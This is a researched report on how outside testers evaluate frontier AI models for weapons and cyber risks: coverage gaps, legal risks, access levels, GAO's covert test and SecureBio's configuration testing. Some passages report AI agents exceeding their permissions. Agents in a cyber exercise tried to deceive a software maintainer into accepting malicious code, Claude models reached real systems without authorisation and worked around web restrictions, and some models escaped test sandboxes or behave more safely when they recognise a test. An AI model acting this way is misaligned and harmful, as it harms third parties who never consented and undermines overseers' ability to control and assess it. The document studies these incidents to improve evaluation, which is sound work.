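Even a full breakdown by category would not show what kind of task the testers tried, which can greatly affect the result. Irregular, an outside security-testing company, tested Beam's cyber abilities with two kinds of private challenges. On individual tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single weakness, Beam's average success rate ranged from 43% to 60% across categories. It completed none of the scenarios that required a whole operation. A team that spent all its hours on individual tasks would have reported a fairly capable attacker, while a team that spent them all on complete scenarios would have reported a failure, even though both could have described their work as the same number of hours of cyber testing.

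The company's own cyber test has a similar imbalance. Of its 50 capture-the-flag challenges, 40 tested individual skills and ten required long operations. The total score therefore mostly reflects individual skills, and a reader interested in complete attacks has to look at the ten long ones separately.

The biology trial with human participants covered even less of the grid. It would fill at most one or two cells, because it tested only novices, at the planning stage, with one configuration. Reflection gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for reconstructing one dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. But no group worked without a model, so the trial could compare the two models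 but could not measure uplift over ordinary resources.

A list of scenarios is more useful than a count of hours. Gray Swan, a company that attacks models with an automated agent, tested whether Beam's safeguards would hold against requests for biological and chemical weapons help. Its agent tried each scenario up to 200 times. Reflection sorts the scenarios by subject and by the step where the imagined attacker is stuck, which is close to a coverage grid. But the report gives the number of biological scenarios as 50, while its breakdown by subject adds up to 150, and the chemical figures have the same mismatch. The breakdown may describe a larger collection from which Gray Swan chose 50, in which case a reader can't tell which subjects it tested.

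### Gaps that public sources document

Some gaps are common enough that readers can check for them in any model report. One is chemistry, which, as Bengio and colleagues note, evaluators have given less attention than biology. When Reflection assessed Beam for severe risks, it used eight biology tests, including agent tasks and the trial with participants, but only one chemistry benchmark, a set of 408 multiple-choice questions. The four risks it rated did not include radiological or nuclear weapons. These weapons do appear in its refusal tests, where Beam refused or redirected 87.8% of harmful requests, but those tests don't measure how well Beam could answer such requests.

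**Languages other than English.** *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same 75 harmful requests in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe responses in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. If the English rate had also been 9.3%, and the requests were independent, the chance of seeing no unsafe responses in 75 would have been less than one in a thousand. An English-only test would have missed this gap, though its size may not apply to leading models, because the model tested is old and much smaller.

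Translating an English test is only a partial remedy. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that requests adapted to local culture exposed failures in leading open models that translated requests had missed. Conversation length also matters. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models became much more vulnerable as conversations grew longer, so tests with a single English request substantially underestimated their vulnerability.

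A model's poor language skills can also look like good safeguards. In the Llama experiment, the researchers found that requests for song lyrics measured ability instead of safety, because the model couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, uses a separate measure to distinguish a model that failed to understand a request from one that handled it safely. Without such a measure, testers could count a confused answer as a success for the safeguards, and the gap would reappear when the next version of the model learned the language better.

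Most of this research is about harms in general. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise that tested two models in ten languages, with people checking an AI judge's verdicts. Its five categories were privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. None was devoted to weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. The evidence is good reason to test dual-use requests in other languages, but it doesn't show how large the gap is for those requests.

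**Images and other media.** The Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical laboratory knowledge, has 279 questions, and 172 of them need images. Reflection left those out and stated that its result applies only to the 107 text questions, which is the right way to report such a gap. The omission doesn't matter for a model that accepts only text, but for one that also accepts images, it would remove more than 60% of the test. Bengio and colleagues note that some systems can already give troubleshooting advice over live video and audio, an ability that a written benchmark can't measure.

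**Long agent tasks** are difficult to build, which affects what developers test. Reflection tests whether Beam refuses harmful actions when it works as an agent, but it excluded weapons and cyber offence from these tests. The company said that realistic simulations are hard to make and that its other evaluations cover those areas. Many of those evaluations measure capability, however, so they don't show whether Beam would refuse. Bengio and colleagues add that biological and chemical evaluations usually examine one tool at a time, though a real project might combine several AI systems. They consider it unclear whether this understates or overstates the risk.

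**Specialised biological models** are trained on biological data and can, for example, design new proteins. They have far less protection than chatbots. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, researchers judged that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source. General-purpose agents can now operate some specialised tools for a user, so testing the chatbot alone could miss what the two can do together. The scope of NTI's group includes both kinds of model and the interaction between them. A developer could do the same by adding to its grid a configuration in which the agent has access to such a tool.

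**Models whose developers publish little.** Stelling and colleagues found that six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published the safety frameworks they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. xAI published a framework that included a commitment to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model report.

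Tests by other organisations fill part of this gap. Reflection ran its biology benchmarks on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and found several of them at least as knowledgeable as Beam. It judged Beam's risk to be limited partly by comparison with these models. The comparisons show how the models perform on tests chosen by one competitor, but not which harms their own developers examined or decided to skip.

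## Getting permission to test

Testers need permission to run the tests they have planned. A developer can let them attack its own model, but it can't let them attack anyone else's computers or excuse them from the criminal law. Permission also affects the evidence, because it determines which configuration of the model testers can use and how aggressively they dare to test it.

### Who can authorise what

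Most specialist testing depends on a contract with the developer, which can give testers access that ordinary customers don't have. In 2025 OpenAI spent several months working with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on safeguards against biological misuse. CyberScoop reported that the company supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and test models with no guardrails. Developers sometimes let rivals test their models too. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models after both companies relaxed their external safeguards.

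Government testers mostly depend on the same kind of consent. AISI gets access to advanced models under voluntary agreements, as Country News notes, and the US scheme for reviewing models before release is also voluntary. The EU has gone further and created a legal power, which matters most for the developers least willing to be tested. Article 92 of its AI Act, passed in 2024, lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine companies that failed to provide access.

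As in a penetration test, testers need the owner's consent before they use a model on someone else's computers. In June 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos reportedly found weaknesses in classified US government systems within hours. Anthropic had been working with the intelligence agencies, according to Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026). Anthropic controlled the model, but only the government could authorize its use on those systems.

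Some people test without asking the developer. A researcher who opens an ordinary account and tries to get help with a weapon is probably breaking the terms of service. Such tests are still useful because they cover the product that the public gets, and the developer has no say in who runs them or what the testers publish. But they are limited to the public configuration.

### What an unauthorised tester risks

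**Account bans** are the most likely consequence. Commercial developers told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, that they monitor how people use their models, and one said it restricts users who break its policies. A ban can end a test halfway through, and a researcher who needs the same account for other work may stop well before that. If an outsider reports a clean result, the tester may have been holding back. A ban also shows that one of the safeguards worked, so the tester should record when it happened.

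**Computer-misuse law** is harder to assess. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Asking a chatbot a prohibited question doesn't much resemble breaking into a computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed their access merely by using information they are entitled to see for an improper purpose. However, the Court left open whether a contract or policy can put part of a system off limits, or whether only a technical barrier can. The Justice Department told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing under the Act.

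It is also unclear whether getting a model to produce harmful output counts as security research. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Harley Geiger, of the Hacking Policy Council, told a workshop that existing law covers security testing of software, but that lawmakers need to extend it explicitly to other AI risks, including harmful outputs. A researcher who gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen hasn't broken into anything, and so can't be sure that protections written for hackers apply.

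Testers have less legal protection in the UK. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence and has no defence for good-faith research. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist can be an offence, so testers may face more legal risk if they succeed in getting a model to produce it. Academic research can, however, count as a reasonable excuse.

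**Export controls** can affect even testers who have a signed contract. US rules restrict the transfer of some technology to other countries, and they generally treat showing it to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Testing teams often include several nationalities, so sharing a transcript with a colleague might count as an export. A practitioner's essay, *Red-teaming*, lists export controls among the obstacles testers share.

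In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control order barring "any foreign national" from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether abroad or in the United States. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* notes that the order covered the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government feared that hostile users could get past the safeguards, and a report from Amazon had added to its concerns, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic didn't think the issue justified the order, and SecurityWeek reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders had asked the government to withdraw it. The government then let over 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos, and by 1 July Fortune (2026) had described the restrictions as short-lived.

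As worded, the order would have barred British government testers as completely as criminals. It also gave outside testers a new reason to consider what their findings might lead to. A report about weak safeguards would normally lead to a fix, but this one contributed to a dispute that cut off all users of two models, including the people testing them.

**Classified nuclear information** can be a legal problem for testers even if nobody leaked it. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design or manufacture of nuclear weapons is secret unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it doesn't need to have come from a government file. If a chatbot worked out an accurate detail of a weapon's design, a tester with no security clearance might be holding classified information. It is unsettled how far the rule applies to private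 citizens. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

The rule also makes it difficult to check whether an answer is right. People with clearance may know, but telling an outside tester that a design detail is correct would give away the secret. An uncleared team can therefore measure how often a model refuses nuclear questions, but it can't properly measure how dangerous the answers are. This may be one reason Reflection's report on its Beam model includes refusal rates for nuclear requests but no test of nuclear ability. A developer that wants such a test needs a government to run it or to supply cleared specialists, and the public will probably see very little of the result.

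### What safe harbours and bug bounties change

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith within stated rules. It deals with two of the risks above, but only where they come from that company. The promise doesn't bind prosecutors or change the rules on exports and nuclear secrets, and it may not cover every product that contains the model. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the Stanford workshop that if a flaw affects a model built into other companies' products, it isn't clear whom a researcher should tell. A researcher who tests one of those products could find it just as unclear whose promise applies.

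In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws. The rules set out what people may attack, so a bounty also gives them permission to test. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which sells bounty programmes, said that these programmes had reduced participants' legal risks and made AI models safer. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim about legal risk is plausible, because a tester who stays within written rules can cite them if the company complains.

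Bounties are less useful for showing that a model is safe. They reward people for finding flaws, so someone who searches for a month and finds nothing earns nothing and may never report the attempt. An unclaimed prize could mean that hundreds of skilled people failed or that very few tried. A developer that cites an unclaimed prize as evidence of safety should publish how many people took part and roughly how long they spent.

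Many speakers at the October 2024 workshop agreed that outside testers of AI needed more legal protection. Amit Elazari of OpenPolicy said that people were urgently embracing red-teaming without giving enough attention to protecting those who do it. The usage policies that Sinha and colleagues described suggest that testers still lacked enough protection in 2025. It is hard to know how much research this has prevented. Geiger told the workshop that real examples of researchers being deterred would greatly help the case for new laws, which suggests that campaigners didn't have many.

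Companies can change their terms at any time, so a tester should read the version in force on the day of the test and keep a copy with the test records. For dangerous subjects, the tester should also check what the promise covers after a successful attack. A company might welcome a report that its safeguards failed but object if the researcher stores the output or shows it to an outside expert to check its accuracy.

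### GAO's covert test

GAO, which usually reviews the work of government, carried out the best-known recent test. It tested private companies' products without their knowledge or permission, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to describe how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and cause economic harm. A university researcher could have tried something similar, but would have had no senator's request to show if a company or the police objected.

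GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November, describes tests of two scenarios that GAO chose after discussions with experts: a bombing intended to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electricity grid intended to cause economic harm. GAO used usage statistics to select the four most popular AI platforms as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned each platform to a scenario and to a letter from A to D, and published the results by letter. It tested each platform once, which gave two tests per scenario.

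The tests took place in spring 2026. Safeguards on every platform reacted by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account. GAO's testers got past them on every platform, and each one produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

Nobody could try the plans out, so GAO worked with experts to decide which parts it could check safely. It then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged all four plans sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. The investigators noted a factual error in one plan and a practical obstacle in another (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*), but such mistakes might only delay an attacker. "Viable" here means that informed people thought a plan would work, and nobody could responsibly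 establish much more than that.

Secrecy is the design's main strength. The companies could not tighten their settings beforehand, and the testers faced the same product as any other customer, including the account monitoring that a test on a special copy can leave out. GAO's threat model is also realistic, since an attacker could easily have access to a popular chatbot and most of a day to spend.

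Four successes in four tests are strong evidence that the safeguards could fail, but they don't provide a failure rate. If testers like GAO's would succeed in only half of such attempts, they would still succeed four times out of four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ = 0.0625). Even that calculation treats the four products and two scenarios as interchangeable, and GAO made only one attempt on each platform.

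Each attempt also involved many requests, so the results don't directly measure how often a platform gives a harmful answer to a single question. GAO's Kevin Walsh described discussing more than 300 of GAO's prompts with one of the companies. The company said that a third had received harmless answers, a third had been refused, and for the other third the model had steered the conversation towards something less harmful. This breakdown doesn't account for the harmful material that GAO obtained, so either the fractions were very approximate or the company and GAO disagreed about which answers were harmless. Walsh replied that the safeguards hadn't worked, because GAO got what it was after. For this purpose he is right, since a safeguard that stops 299 requests has still failed if one more gives the attacker what he needs, though the 299 may have slowed him down or drawn attention to his account.

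GAO's table of results puts refusals, removed information and suspended accounts in one row, with a tick for every platform, so a reader can't tell how many platforms suspended anyone. The difference matters because a refusal delays a user by a few seconds, whereas a suspension could end the attempt, or at least force the user to find another account, and might lead the company to call the police.

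The test can't support a ranking of the platforms either. Safeguards failed on all four, and the two scenarios may not have been equally hard. GAO assigned the scenarios at random, so it didn't choose which companies got the easier one, but with only two platforms per scenario, chance could still have favoured some of them. Readers couldn't rank the companies anyway, because the platforms are identified only by letter.

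GAO says that the information was not new, and that the platforms assembled it into viable plans within hours "rather than weeks or months", in the words of its summary page. If that is right, the platforms would save an attacker a great deal of time. But the experiment measured only the hours, because it had no comparison group of people working without AI. A capable person with a search engine might have taken a week or a weekend.

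All four companies replied that their products had improved since the tests. Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, and said it took the finding seriously but couldn't verify GAO's results. It also objected to the comparison between models, and said it layers its safeguards because it assumes people can defeat any single one. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

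Anthropic's complaint about verification is partly justified, because GAO kept the prompts and plan details out of its report for safety, so outsiders have to trust its judgement. But GAO discussed its prompts with at least one company, and developers keep their own records, so a confidential check seems possible in principle. Google's point is also fair, since about seven months passed between April and the report's release. Still, a newer model isn't necessarily more resistant, and the companies' statements don't establish whether the current ones are. GAO could find out by repeating both scenarios several times on each of the four current platforms.

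### When the model goes beyond its permission

GAO's testers decided what to do with the answers they got, but an agent with web access can act before anyone decides whether it should. Neither the testers nor the developer can consent on behalf of the people the agent affects.

AISI had this problem in July 2026, in a test that the models' developers had fully authorised. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as it normally did then. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 out-of-scope actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. A person caught the attempt, and AISI found no evidence of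 real-world harm.

Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two came from one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures shouldn't be read as rates for ordinary use, because they describe one exercise with unusual settings, and in some runs a faulty task description led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. GitHub, which hosted the software project, confirmed that some of the agent's activity had broken its terms of service. The government body had signed agreements, but its testing still broke a third party's rules, as the researcher with an unauthorised account had done.

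AISI had not told the agents to stay off other people's systems, because it hadn't been clear before that they needed this instruction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during exercises built by one outside partner. The partner had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic didn't identify the fourth case, from January 2026, until August, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An organisation with fewer records, or less computing power to search them, might never have found the fourth case.

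After these incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the practices the company asked every such tester to adopt when the tests resumed. The testing environment should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. They should also check that the task has a solution, watch each run as it happens and stop it if the model goes out of scope. Every prompt should give the model its rules of engagement by listing the permitted targets and actions. Anthropic wants testers to phrase the limits as instructions. If the connection turns out to be open, an instruction not to use the internet still applies, whereas a model told that there is no internet has a reason to treat a real website as part of the simulation.

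Tests with written limits still need a secure environment. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had disclosed a case in which models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. AISI staff must now justify giving agents internet access in a cyber test, where previously they gave it by default.

The problem extends beyond cyber exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes things that Claude did on real websites during tests and in the company's own work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. By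 its own assessment, the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier cyber incidents. It left out the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing their weaknesses.

Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This protects website owners who never agreed to take part, but it makes the tests less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and because agents needed to download tools. Without those tools, an agent may fail at a task it could otherwise complete. AISI is trying to keep some of the realism by building finer controls over what agents can reach. Until such controls are common, anyone comparing test results from before and after these changes should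 check whether the agents had live web access both times.

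## What testers are given: model versions, information and time

Two tests of the same model can differ in many conditions besides live web access, and outside testers depend on the developer for most of these. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the versions of the model that testers can use, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. Outside testers often get little of all three, which makes them more likely to miss a dangerous ability. If a model report mentions "external testing" without these details, readers can't tell how much to trust the results.

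### Model versions

Testers who get no access before release have to use the public product with its safeguards on, and limits on how many requests customers can make may leave them with too few answers for reliable statistics. They also can't find anything dangerous until the public already has the model.

Developers can offer more than this before release. Charnock and colleagues use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box, but their black-box access is broader than the name suggests. Testers can only send requests and read the replies, but they may be able to do this with versions the public never sees. One version might not have been trained to refuse harmful requests, and another might run without the outer classifiers. Testers may also get checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes to work through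 a problem before answering. The chain of thought can help them tell whether a model failed at a task or held back.

With grey-box access, testers can also train the model further on their own data, see the classifiers' output for each request, and read log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. Log-probabilities make some measurements more precise. Suppose a model picks the right letter on a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. A tester who asks ten times has about a 15% chance of seeing at most one right answer, and about the same chance of seeing five or more. With log-probabilities, the tester could read the 30% directly. They help less if the model reasons at length before it answers, because the figure then depends on the reasoning it wrote in that particular attempt.

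White-box testers can read and change the model's internal calculations and inspect the classifiers separately. Researchers have used these methods on openly available models to find harmful abilities that questioning had missed. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried them on a closed model. Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab that tests models for deception, argues that outside testers now need white-box access because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave more safely during them. Asking such a model more questions may not solve the problem.

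### Information about the model

Developers can tell testers about the training data, the product in which people will use the model, their own test results, and the safeguards. This information can change how testers interpret a failure. For example, a model might fail a virology question because the developer removed the relevant papers from its training data, or because the developer told it to avoid the subject in its system prompt (its standing instructions). A tester who has the system prompt and a list of topics excluded from the training data is much more likely to work out which.

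The company's own results are also useful, but some developers share them in much more detail than others. OpenAI once told METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was of some use, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. Full transcripts would let testers check whether a model got a low score because it lacked the ability or because the company ran a poor test. But transcripts can contain hazardous material or show where safeguards are weak, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers remove sensitive details that aren't central to the results, or restrict the riskiest reports to testers with strong security.

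Details of the safeguards can save testers a lot of time. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI information about how their safeguards work, known weaknesses, and the scores classifiers gave to requests. An ordinary attacker would have to discover much of this alone, so testers should record this help the way a leg-up is recorded in a bank security test.

### Time

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. Testers have often had much less. In 2025, outside testers had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

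With three weeks or less, testers can run existing benchmarks and try basic attacks, but they usually can't design new tests, build better scaffolding or repeat tests that went wrong. Finding no problems in one week therefore mostly rules out obvious ones. Effort also depends on the number of testers. Ten people working for five days put in more hours than two people working for twenty, but they have less chance to study a strange result and design the next test around it.

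Besides costing more, longer tests have to start earlier. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so testers who start a month early may be testing something different from what the public gets. A developer could give testers an early version for the slow work and the final version for a shorter retest.

More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, log-probabilities reduce the number of times testers need to repeat a test, which helps if time is short, but a thousand pages of documents are little use to testers with only four days. Some problems, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves), are also very hard to find without white-box access, however much testers have read about the model.

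### Access levels and the EU Code

The Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to give outside testers "appropriate" access, but it doesn't say exactly what that means. It names three standards that could count as appropriate: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level (AL) for each.

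| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Model versions and tools | Unreleased versions, including some without refusals or classifiers; chain of thought | AL1, plus further training, log-probabilities and classifier responses | AL2, plus full access to internal calculations and classifiers |
| Information | System prompt, outline of training data, statements about internal tests, description of safeguards | AL1, plus detailed test methods and product settings | AL2, plus full internal reports, transcripts and filter thresholds |
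| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Possible use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Very large gains in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

They consider AL1 the minimum that the Code allows. By that reading, a week with an unreleased model falls short of the lowest level, even if the testers had a version without refusals. They think developers could already provide AL2 without significant security risks.

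This is one interpretation of the Code, and a developer could dispute parts of it. For example, the Code requires developers to give outside testers the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the chain of thought, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that testers probably need the same before release. This inference seems reasonable because the security risks are similar. They also based "best practice" partly on what companies publicly say they do. If every company gave testers very little, this method would set a low standard.

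The requirement of 20 business days is firmer because the number comes from the Code. However, this minimum is the same for AL1 and AL2, even though Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 testers as having too little time to design or repeat tests and AL2 testers as having longer. Developers can also mix levels, perhaps by offering AL2 tools for only a week. A model report should therefore describe the versions, information and time separately instead of giving only a level.

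### The developers' side

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, describes how the Forum's members, who are AI developers, approach outside testing. Outside testers can check a developer's own work, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum says that outside testing can complement internal testing but not replace it, and that the right access for testers depends on the purpose of the testing.

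To repeat a developer's test, testers need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact requests and the scoring rules. To attack the safeguards, they need a version with realistic safeguards, and it helps to know which weaknesses the developer has already found. For testers measuring abilities with their own methods, the Forum says a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". This is much weaker than AL1, which includes such a version as a minimum.

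The Forum wants developers to give testers "only the minimum information necessary". This caution is reasonable because a criminal who obtained a model without refusals could use it immediately, and a list of weaknesses in the safeguards would show an attacker where to start. Charnock and colleagues add that log-probabilities can reveal some of a model's design, and that testers who work for several companies could unintentionally pass on trade secrets. The Forum therefore expects testers to sign confidentiality agreements and prove that they can protect sensitive material before they receive it.

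Another concern is that repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of computing power and staff time, and the Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure work. Developers also need staff to set up secure access and answer questions, often just before a release, when they are busy.

The developer usually decides what counts as "minimum necessary", but a company that hasn't noticed a weakness may not realise which version of the model would expose it. Charnock and colleagues think measures from other industries could deal with most of the risks: temporary accounts, logs of everything testers open, on-site reading rooms, and interfaces that let testers study a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. Some newer privacy tools are still too inefficient for very large computations, so these measures may not be enough for every white-box test.

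Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that testers also need to keep some test questions private. If testers run those questions on a developer's servers, the developer may be able to read them and could train its next model to answer or refuse them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, keeps some questions entirely private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on its other questions. It gives developers summary scores so that they can't single out particular tasks, and forbids them to train on any of its tests.

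### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

A recent test of an OpenAI model is a good example of what testers can learn from having several versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates as well as the results:

- **26 October:** SecureBio received access.
- **30 October:** It gave OpenAI its first findings.
- **6 November:** OpenAI supplied updated configurations that were candidates for release.
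- **13 November:** SecureBio delivered its final report.
- **17 November:** OpenAI released the model.

SecureBio had 15 weekdays from first access to final report, five fewer than the 20 given in the Code. It had the updated configurations for only the last week.

The versions shared an underlying checkpoint but had different safeguards. Some had the full safeguards planned for the public product. Another had its outer biological classifiers switched off but kept any refusals OpenAI had trained into it. A third kind, which OpenAI never released, had neither the classifiers nor the trained refusals. SecureBio's tests included knowledge questions, agent tasks and open-ended probing by virologists. The most important finding came from a benchmark of hazardous agent tasks.

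| Configuration | Requests refused on this benchmark |
|---|---|
| Full public safeguards (three configurations) | 100% |
| Outer classifiers off, early version | 2.1% |
| Outer classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| No biological safeguards | 0% |

If SecureBio had tested only the public configurations, it would have reported a clean result on this benchmark, which would have been accurate but would have hidden that the outer classifiers provided almost all the protection. Earlier OpenAI checkpoints had refused every request even with those classifiers off. In some cases the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra replaced a dangerous input with a harmless one and continued to help. SecureBio notes that the substitution reduces the direct risk, but that a user could still apply the help to something harmful.

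Testers also needed the version with no safeguards. It scored 69.8% on the benchmark, slightly below the 72.8% that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, scored without safeguards. This showed that the model could do much of what the benchmark tested and that its refusals were holding back a real ability. On the Virology Capabilities Test, all four versions that SecureBio plotted scored between about 59% and 62%, against 21.6% for human experts. Those scores leave out refused questions, so they don't show how much help a member of the public would get.

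The model's own refusals matter even though it rarely refused and the classifiers blocked everything. SecureBio points out that attackers might get past the classifiers, and that OpenAI might switch them off for trusted customers. Suppose a trick gets past the classifiers once in every hundred attempts. If the model refuses 2.1% of the requests that reach it, about 98 in every 10,000 attempts will get through both layers, compared with ten if it refuses 90%. This calculation assumes that the trick doesn't also make the model less likely to refuse, which may be optimistic.

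After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied the updated version that refused every request. Reporting it early probably mattered a great deal, because if SecureBio had waited until its final report, OpenAI would have had only four days, including a weekend, to correct the problem before the planned release.

The repair is encouraging, but rerunning the same benchmark can't show whether the updated version would also refuse related requests. Even so, the testers found a weakness they would have missed in the public product, and OpenAI responded to it before release.

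Results from less protected versions can mislead readers in the opposite direction. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both Astra models solved an exercise on a practice company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, and it states in its summary that the results do not reflect performance with those safeguards active, as they are in public use.

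### Why access is not enough

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. In response, the US think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which asks how to make sure this access produces useful results. Someone who has full access to a model but only runs one public benchmark overnight will learn less than a skilled team that spends a month questioning a version that doesn't refuse requests.

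*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "assurance levels" that describe how much confidence an outside assessment can provide. The higher levels require greater access, but they also require assessors to rely less on the company's own statements and to examine the company as well as its model. The lowest level matches the best current practice. The highest level, at which assessors could rule out significant deception by the company, is not yet achievable.

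Testers also need to choose their own methods, because a company that provides every version of its model could still control the result by deciding which questions testers ask. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to set their own measures instead of only checking the company's. SecureBio accepted OpenAI's suggestions on how to get the best performance from the model, but chose the methods itself. It also had results from earlier checkpoints, so it could tell that the low refusal rate was a change for the worse, which access to GPT-6.2 Astra alone would not have shown.

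Outsiders also need to know what access the testers had. SecureBio promises to publish the configurations and length of access for each assessment, and to say when it thinks its access was inadequate and how that affects its judgement. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for the same openness. It also calls for evaluators to be independent of the companies, and for several organisations with different expertise to be involved and free to explain where they disagree.

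Finally, someone has to act on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators working inside a company may achieve little if they have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on its decisions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends clear procedures for raising serious concerns and detailed public reports at least every three months. OpenAI's response to SecureBio was useful because it came before release, but the published account does not suggest that SecureBio could have delayed the release if OpenAI had disagreed.

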